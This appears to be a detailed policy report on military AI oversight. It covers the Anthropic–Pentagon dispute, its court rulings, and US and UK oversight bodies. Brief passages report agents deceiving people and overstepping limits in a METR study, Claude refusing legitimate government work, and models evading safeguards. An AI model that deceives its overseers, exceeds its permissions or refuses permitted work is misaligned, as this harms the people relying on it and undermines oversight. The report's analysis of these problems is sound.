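Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main AI rules, *JSP 936*, in November 2024. They apply to AI in general, including software that advises an officer, and not only to weapons. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams have to assess ethical risks from planning onwards, refer serious ones to more senior people, and keep evidence that the system is safe and reliable. The ministry's five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability.

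On paper this closes the gap in the American directive. Britain must also review the legality of new weapons under a treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol and reviews new weapons as a matter of its own policy. But JSP 936 is an internal rule that the ministry enforces itself. There is little public evidence of how its officers have applied it, so the comparison is mostly between written rules.

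### What China's purchases reveal

China's Equipment Development Department oversees weapons development and purchasing. It is part of the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China does not appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936 that names who must approve a military AI system, so researchers have to work mainly from tenders, academic papers and official speeches.

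Tenders give the most concrete evidence. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020. The centre's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) covered more than 2,800 award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutes won the most contracts, but many private firms and universities also supplied the military. The military's buyers seem numerous and fairly scattered, so it is unlikely that one office in Beijing picks every system.

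A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether the product worked, what tests it passed or whether a commander trusted it. China publishes no tenders for its most secret projects. Its diplomats have supported a ban on some autonomous weapons, but they define the unacceptable kind so narrowly that a weapon a person can switch off might not qualify. Like Britain, China has joined the treaty on weapons reviews, but it has disclosed little about how it conducts them.

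### What the military inherits from the labs

The Pentagon can add filters to a commercial model, train it further and restrict who uses it. But it starts with whatever behaviour the lab's training produced, including behaviour nobody intended. Two of the Pentagon's suppliers, Google and OpenAI, took part in the METR study that found agents deceiving people and overstepping their limits. The military's versions may behave better than the in-house models METR studied, but the department would need to run its own tests to find out.

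Labs' release decisions also affect which models the military gets, and when. The 30-day target counts from public release, so when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it also kept that model off the Pentagon's normal route. A model released too early would reach military users within a month under the same target.

Disclosure matters just as much. Gemini had been on GenAI.mil for about five months when its break-ins happened in May 2026, and Google did not disclose them until September. There seems to be no public record of whether Google told the Pentagon sooner.

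Fixes to AI models may reach soldiers later than they reach ordinary customers. Under Trump's June order, agencies must ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change a model without government knowledge and approval. This sensibly protects troops from losing a tool during an operation. But a lab that discovers a dangerous flaw would also need approval before installing a substantial fix, and it may not know how the military is using the model on a classified network.

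Michael has said that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model. After the department excluded Anthropic in a dispute over terms of use, it needed more than six months to move its classified work to other suppliers, and in September he estimated that about 90% had moved. Buying from several labs makes losing one supplier less disruptive, but it protects less against faults the labs share, since they use similar training methods and their models may fail in similar ways.

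Nvidia's Nemotron models offer a partial alternative, because government engineers can inspect and modify them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that this openness improves security, though he has a commercial interest in the claim. With an open model, the Pentagon can at least keep a copy that the supplier cannot change, and repair it without waiting for the supplier. But it would need enough skilled staff to do the testing that it now largely leaves to the labs.

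## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use

Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon expelled the company in 2026 because it would not fully accept an any-lawful-use term, which lets the military use a model for any legal purpose. The dispute became a test of whether an AI company has any say in how the military uses its models.

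### Two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed its 2025 agreement with the company.

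In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Better models might eventually resolve the weapons objection, but the surveillance objection is harder to resolve because it partly concerns gaps in the law. A contract allowing all lawful uses would permit anything the law fails to prohibit.

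Pete Hegseth made the term compulsory in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as something the Pentagon can't do without. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

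### The ban

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Under that wording, a company that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude for its own accounting. The government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power.

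On 3 March Hegseth formally issued two supply-chain risk designations against Anthropic, under separate statutes. Such a designation lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its contracts. The main justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic himself. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Yet on 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

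Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the second statute.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision Congress passed after concern in 2010 about attacks on defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
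| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

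Judge Rita Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, in contract negotiations and in public, which is close to the opposite of sabotage. The government also did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. The government then dropped its claim about interference during an operation and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. That left the Pentagon's distrust as the only difference between Anthropic and other suppliers, and Lin held that distrust of a difficult supplier was not enough to meet the statute.

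Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress required. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work. In his letters, he asserted that none were available without discussing any, although the department could have stopped buying Claude. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used Michael's instead. This mattered because Michael, as a negotiator, had an interest in the outcome.

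Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its speech and by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The announcements came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had grown. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority, and she left the Pentagon free to drop the company by lawful means.

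### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on how Anthropic's training affects the product. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says the majority held that "manipulate" covers skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas reasoned that a company "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" might supply a model that fails when a defence system depends on it.

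The majority relied on Claude's refusal of requests from government users and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed its use in an overseas operation. Both look weaker as evidence in the California record. The refusals described there happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation seems to have begun with an Anthropic executive's question to a software supplier, and Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Still, the refusals show that a model can turn down legitimate government work without anyone intending it, and a commander has good reason to worry about that.

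The Pentagon had not given Anthropic the advance notice that section 4713 requires. The majority considered this harmless because Anthropic was able to respond afterwards and its answers did not change Hegseth's decision. On free speech, the majority found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the 2018 act to stop hostile actors who use deception, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary’s demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department".

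The difference between "adversary" and "any person" in the statutes explains much of the split between the courts. According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reading of section 3252 rather than rejecting it. But the difference in wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, since they were looking at largely the same events. The majority's account fits the narrow measure before them, because a buyer that considers a contract term essential will want to remove a supplier that refuses it. It fits the wider ban much less well, because barring every defence contractor from all business with Anthropic did nothing to make Pentagon systems more reliable and is hard to explain except as punishment.

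### Deference, and where the cases stand

Judges usually defer more to the executive on national security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguity in the government's favour, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference but required evidence of an actual risk.

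Courts have most reason to defer to the government on predictions about war, which judges are badly placed to make. But a court can examine the technical question of whether Anthropic can access a model on a classified network, and the government abandoned its position on that question when Anthropic produced evidence. If Lin had deferred on that point too, a basic mistake about how the product works would probably have gone uncorrected.

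Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and the court does not seem to have answered by the start of December. Such requests rarely succeed, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. The government was also expected to appeal against Lin's judgment, but it is unclear whether it has.

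For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own systems and contracts. Contractors can still use Claude for unrelated work. According to Steptoe, by mid-October the department had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

### An elected government and a private veto

The Pentagon holds that elected officials and the law should determine how the military fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but the public has no such power over Amodei. If each supplier added its own moral limits, the country's defence would depend on the views of a few executives, which could change with a new owner. Commanders also need to know before an operation whether a tool will work. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would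 have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If so, the proposal was seriously flawed, because nobody should have to phone a company for permission during a missile attack.

Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe, and may tell the public why. The maker of a model often knows its weaknesses better than the buyer does. The government can still buy from someone else, build its own system or ask Congress for new powers, so refusing a sale does not put the supplier in command. When a supplier objects publicly, voters also learn about military uses of AI that they would otherwise not hear about. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage debate among the people who best understand the technology.

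These principles conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuits. The Pentagon may insist on its term, Anthropic may decline it, and the two can stop working together, as Anthropic had offered to do. Michael's complaint about real-time permission is a good reason to reject the contract, but not to threaten the company's other business. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusal riskier, because a supplier can now lose its place in other companies' defence work as well as its own contract. Henderson's objection therefore seems stronger than the majority's answer to it, even if the Pentagon was right to want a different supplier.

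### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI has published parts of the agreement, which lets the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but it also listed mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons as red lines. The published wording on weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearance. In March it added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

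Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. His verdict should be discounted somewhat, because he was criticising a direct competitor on the day he lost the Pentagon's business. But he had a point about the wording, since a promise to require human control wherever existing rules require it adds little to those rules. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to uses the law allowed.

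On the other hand, OpenAI's technical arrangement could be stronger than anything Anthropic had. A company that runs its own filters may be able to block a request, whereas Anthropic could only object to a request if it heard of it. This kind of control worried the D.C. Circuit. It is unclear how much of it OpenAI would keep on the most secret networks, or under Trump's June order restricting suppliers' changes to models.

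Much less is public about Google, xAI and the other companies with classified agreements. Hegseth's January strategy applies to them too, so they have presumably accepted the any-lawful-use term. He told Anthropic in February that none of his other suppliers had ever raised its concerns. But some Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

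### Who would notice a breach

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out what Anthropic could and could not do once Claude Gov was on Pentagon systems:

| Limit | Type | What Anthropic can do after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing | Contractual | Object or go to court, if it learns of a breach |
| Habits the model learned in training, including any refusals | Technical | Nothing, until the Pentagon accepts a new model |
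| Software that scores prompts for risk | Monitoring only | Nothing: Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot block a request |
| Replacement of the model | Technical, with Pentagon approval | Offer a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test first |

Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes some misuse harder, but it cannot enforce a contract clause about purpose. A model might refuse an obvious request to track a political opponent, but surveillance can also be split into thousands of ordinary tasks, such as matching names or summarising messages, without any single prompt revealing the purpose. The same model may also refuse a harmless question from a disease researcher.

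Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have had to learn of a breach from someone else. The department's own users and network staff are best placed to notice one. A contractor such as Palantir, which built Maven, may see part of the activity, but it has its own contracts to protect and its staff are bound to secrecy. The executive's question about the overseas operation, which was put to another supplier, shows how indirect Anthropic's knowledge was. Michael then cited the question as evidence against Anthropic.

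### Contract terms as oversight

A supplier has the most influence before it signs a contract. Afterwards, a clause like Anthropic's gives it a right to complain about conduct it can't observe. The clause may still restrain officials who want to follow the rules, and it gives military lawyers a text to cite, but it does little against an official willing to break it in secret.

A lab's influence before signing a contract depends on whether the Pentagon has other suppliers, and Michael said in September that most of the classified work had already moved to them. The Pentagon needs only one capable supplier to accept its terms, so one lab's refusal can delay a use or make it more expensive but probably can't prevent it. Labs could refuse together, but they are competitors, and each would gain from being the first to accept.

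Anthropic's refusal did more to inform the public than to restrict the Pentagon. It forced the Pentagon to state its position, and the lawsuit put the government's whole administrative record on the public docket, along with sworn evidence about how the department tests models. There is no such record when a supplier quietly accepts the term. Without the dispute, few outsiders would have learned that Anthropic never receives the risk software's scores, or that the Pentagon's technology chief had written the risk assessment on a company he was negotiating with.

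A rule about domestic surveillance or autonomous killing would be more secure in a statute than in a company's terms of use. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever AI model it used, and elected legislators would have passed it, which answers the department's best objection to Anthropic's clause. Someone with access to the classified network would still have to check that the military obeyed the law.

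## Who checks secret military AI work

Most outsiders have no access to classified networks, and most AI laws exclude military work.

### Military exclusions from AI law

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion, in Article 2(3), covers private suppliers as well as ministries. Because it is limited to exclusive use, the Act applies to police use of a system borrowed from the army, even briefly. A lab that sells the same model to hospitals and armies must also still follow the Act for civilian uses. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so their military AI falls under national law, each ministry's own rules and the international law of war.

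The United States has no general AI statute. Civilian agencies follow a 2025 White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, which requires testing and human oversight for AI uses with serious consequences. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks, weapons, and systems used for intelligence or to command forces. The category includes a model that helps choose targets but not the Pentagon's payroll software.

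The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on national security AI filled this gap until Trump's memorandum replaced it in June 2026. The White House gave officials 90 days to issue a classified annex and write a new policy for national security systems that was as consistent with the civilian rules as they considered appropriate. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The unclassified text requires several reports to the president's advisers but none to Congress.

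Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, sees more continuity than change in the new memorandum but asks whether anyone will trust this White House to carry it out. The privacy group EPIC is harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance, but the executive branch checks its own compliance, which makes oversight by Congress and the auditors who report to it more important.

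### What secrecy does to the usual checks

Secrecy weakens each of the ordinary checks on government in a different way:

| Check | What secrecy does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Officials withhold documents, and sources risk prosecution | Announcements, some contract notices, leaks |
| Freedom-of-information requests | US law exempts properly classified records, and agencies can sometimes refuse to confirm that a record exists | Unclassified policies and contracts, often late and with parts blacked out |
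| Outside research | Researchers can't test the military's version of a model or see how staff use it | Tests of the commercial version, which may behave differently |
| Court review | People must show that a secret activity harmed them, and the government can keep state secrets out of the case | Lawsuits by people or companies that already have evidence |
| Legislative debate | Members discuss classified matters behind closed doors and can't repeat them | Open debate on the public text of a bill |

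The rule that plaintiffs must show harm is a serious obstacle. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. If an AI system on a classified network wrongly marked someone as a threat, that person would probably have the same difficulty. Anthropic, by contrast, could sue the Pentagon because it was the target of a public decision and had taken part in the negotiations.

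Legislators may know about a problem but be unable to start a public debate about it. In 2011 two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned that the government had secretly reinterpreted a surveillance law, but they could not say how. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

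### What Congress can see and change

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, although their staff do. The law requires that the intelligence committees be kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon's programmes and operations. But for the Pentagon's most secret programmes, the defence secretary can restrict some information to the eight chairs and senior opposition members of the defence committees. A sensitive AI project could therefore comply with the law even if no other legislators knew its details.

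The committees' main tool is the annual defence authorisation act, which sets military policy and recommends spending. The latest act in force, for fiscal 2026, became law in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop common methods for assessing AI models, and a steering committee to study much more advanced AI. The committees want to speed up the use of AI as well as control it. The House intelligence committee's draft for the same year, listed by the U.S. Congress, had sections on banning the Chinese model DeepSeek from intelligence systems and on reviewing AI for deployment faster.

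The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions:

- Operators must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control.
- The weapon must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
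- The Pentagon's internal review of autonomous weapons, now only a department directive, would become law.
- The Pentagon must keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The first two would make the directive's vague requirement of "appropriate" human judgment somewhat more specific. Records of target selection would be especially useful to investigators, who could compare what the system recommended with what the officer knew. The draft still encourages the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons widely. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

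These provisions were not yet law at the start of December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders were finishing a joint text and expected to release it within days. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably pass too, but the AI rules could change or disappear in the final version.

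Congress also depends on the executive branch for information, and in November 2026 the administration tightened its control over what Congress receives. White House Counsel Will Scharf told agencies that they need his office's approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the administration about congressional inquiries and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). The order covers the labs that supply the Pentagon, so if a legislator asked OpenAI or Google how the military was using its model, the company would have to consult the administration before answering.

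Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege to keep White House deliberations confidential. The privilege has limits, and Congress can challenge a claim in court, though that could take years. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, and many have promised to investigate AI companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The new majority can issue subpoenas, which Democrats could not do in opposition, but it may have to wait for the courts to enforce them.

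### The audit office and the inspector general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It has a legal right to see most agency records, its staff can hold clearances, and it can give Congress a classified version of a report. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. GAO's main weakness is that it can only recommend changes. The Pentagon can also restrict how much of GAO's work the public sees. In 2026, for the first time in more than 20 years, defence officials blocked the release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter by labelling it controlled information, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

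The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and can audit programmes, investigate misconduct and subpoena documents from contractors. A 2020 audit found that military units and contractors working on AI did not consistently protect their data against cyberattacks. The audit took place before the Pentagon had frontier models, so it is a poor guide to current practice. However, an inspector could examine today's classified networks in the same way.

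The inspector general is less independent on secret work, because the defence secretary can stop an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence. The inspector general must then tell Congress. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

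### The independent test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office approves test plans for major programmes and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon cannot enter full production until the office has reported on its tests, but an unfavourable report does not stop production. In 2024 the office issued the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

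In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The civilian cut was much deeper when measured by authorised posts, from 126 to 30. Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office had partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

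GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with too much work and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. The number of programmes the office oversaw had been stable for several years, then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. The staff cuts don't explain the whole fall, because some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any case of this.

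For AI, the most important gap may be in the oversight of rapid purchases. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts under a streamlined procurement route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told GAO that the armed services could use such routes to avoid testing required by law. A chatbot the Pentagon buys as a commercial service may never appear on the list. The Senate's draft act would make the test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt, yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

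On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, including DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published four months earlier. Readers now need a military access card to see them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Democratic legislators protested, saying the law requires the office to publish these reports online. Legislators can still get the reports, but voters and independent researchers can't use them to judge how Congress responds.

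### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026 to help the Pentagon learn more about its AI suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that hold or are bidding for Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did.

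The defence secretary would have 180 days to write regulations requiring several kinds of report:

- Suppliers would describe their security measures, including who can reach a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A thief with the weights could run the model.
- They would disclose past security incidents and alarming behaviour by their models, such as evading safeguards or acting without instructions.
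- At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete.
- They would report an acute national security risk, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours.

News reports disagree about who must meet the bill's seven-day deadline. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that suppliers would have to disclose an important vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it material. The Vanguard USA, a minor outlet that cites the bill's text, says the secretary would have seven days to pass an urgent warning to the armed services committees. Senator Gillibrand's office says her June bill included the suppliers' duty. The new bill may contain both deadlines, or some of the coverage may have confused the two bills.

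S. 5601 would fix a real problem. Under the bill, Google would probably have had to tell the Pentagon about Gemini's break-ins within days or at the next certification, instead of deciding for itself when to disclose them. Regular certification also makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody asked.

But the bill mainly covers the labs' security and would reveal little about what the military does with their models. Gillibrand's June bill went further by requiring the Pentagon to notify the defence committees 15 days before certain high-consequence uses of AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in some circumstances, according to Defense One (2026). Both kinds of reporting would be useful, because a secure model can still give a commander bad advice.

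S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and does not seem to have advanced by the start of December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it or add it to another bill. In October, Banks also asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on insider threats at AI companies, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. Hegseth could order that briefing without waiting for a new law.

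### Parliament's view of British military AI

Members of Britain's Parliament have no annual defence policy bill to which they could add rules on military AI. The House of Commons Defence Committee can hold inquiries and question ministers, but ministers decide which classified material it sees. In January 2025 the committee reported a gap between the Ministry of Defence's ambitions for AI and what the ministry was doing. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged caution on AI in weapons and asked for a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined to adopt one.

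Two other bodies can see more. The National Audit Office has a legal right to the ministry's records and reports to Parliament, much as GAO does in the United States. The Intelligence and Security Committee sees highly classified material about the intelligence agencies and the military's intelligence staff, but the prime minister nominates its members and can keep sensitive material out of its published reports. The committee also does not oversee most of the armed forces, so an ordinary unit's use of AI for targeting would normally fall to the Defence Committee, which has weaker access.

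Even the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has the best access of any committee, can go years without learning of a serious failure. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence leaked the personal details of thousands of Afghans who had asked to move to Britain, and from September 2023 a court order prevented anyone from reporting it. The committee learned of the leak only when the order ended in July 2025. The case did not involve AI, but a serious failure of a military AI system could stay hidden from Parliament in the same way.

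American legislators have stronger oversight tools than British legislators because they can write detailed conditions into a law that the Pentagon needs every year. Britain's internal rules on military AI are broader than the Pentagon's, but Parliament has less power than Congress to find out whether the Ministry of Defence follows them.

### The case for secrecy and for reviewers with clearance

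There are good reasons to keep much of this work secret. An adversary that learns which weather, camouflage or false data confuses a targeting system can exploit that weakness in battle. Facts that seem harmless can also become dangerous when combined. The Pentagon gave this reason for withdrawing the test reports, arguing that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That danger is real and grows as AI improves, but it is a weaker reason for removing reports that had been public for up to 25 years, because foreign governments have presumably kept copies.

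Officials also classify too much, by the Pentagon's own account. In an October 2026 memo, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications" and for delaying the release of important information. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the department has a backlog of roughly 140 million pages and will test an AI system to help with it. If the trial succeeds, the system would become the single reference for the department's original classification decisions. It could speed the release of harmless material, but it could also repeat one mistake across thousands of documents, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

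Secrecy can also hide ordinary negligence. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the victims' widows because of the secret equipment on board. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about that equipment but described maintenance failures.

Reviewers with security clearance could check secret work without publishing the details. Outside testing organisations currently lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, as Representative Josh Gottheimer points out, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But the government grants clearances and could pay for the capacity. Nuclear weapons oversight provides a precedent. Since the late 1980s, an independent safety board with cleared staff has inspected the Energy Department's weapons facilities and published recommendations.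 The board can't close a facility, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its recommendations and explain any rejection.

A similar reviewer for military AI would need access to the models and the records of their use, staff who understand both AI and combat, and a budget that the Pentagon does not control. It could publish how many systems it had examined, how many had failed and whether officials had corrected the faults, without describing any system. The test office's annual reports did something similar for weapons. Congress had required by law that those reports be published, but the Pentagon still took them off its website, so a new reviewer would need its own way to publish.

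## What the law requires of AI companies and how it is enforced

AI laws largely exempt military work but apply to the labs' civilian models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at frontier models. Most of these laws require labs to describe their own safety measures and report certain incidents. Only the EU's AI Act lets a regulator order a model off the market.

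### Who must comply

Legislators can't easily define a dangerous model, so they mostly go by how much computing a company used to train it. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks to health, safety, security or basic rights, if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times as many, and counts the later stages of training as well as pretraining (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Most of the law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This revenue test spares small firms the paperwork, but it would also exempt a well-funded newcomer with a very capable model and few customers.

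| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that put models with systemic risk on the EU market | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers, on terms close to California's |
| In-house use | Partly: the duties reach back into the development of a marketed model, but research before release is exempt | Yes, in the safety framework and in regular summaries | Yes, on terms close to California's |
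| What a lab must publish | A summary of its training data; under the Code, summaries of its safety framework and model reports where needed to manage risk | Its safety framework; a transparency report with each new model | Its safety framework; a transparency report with each new model |
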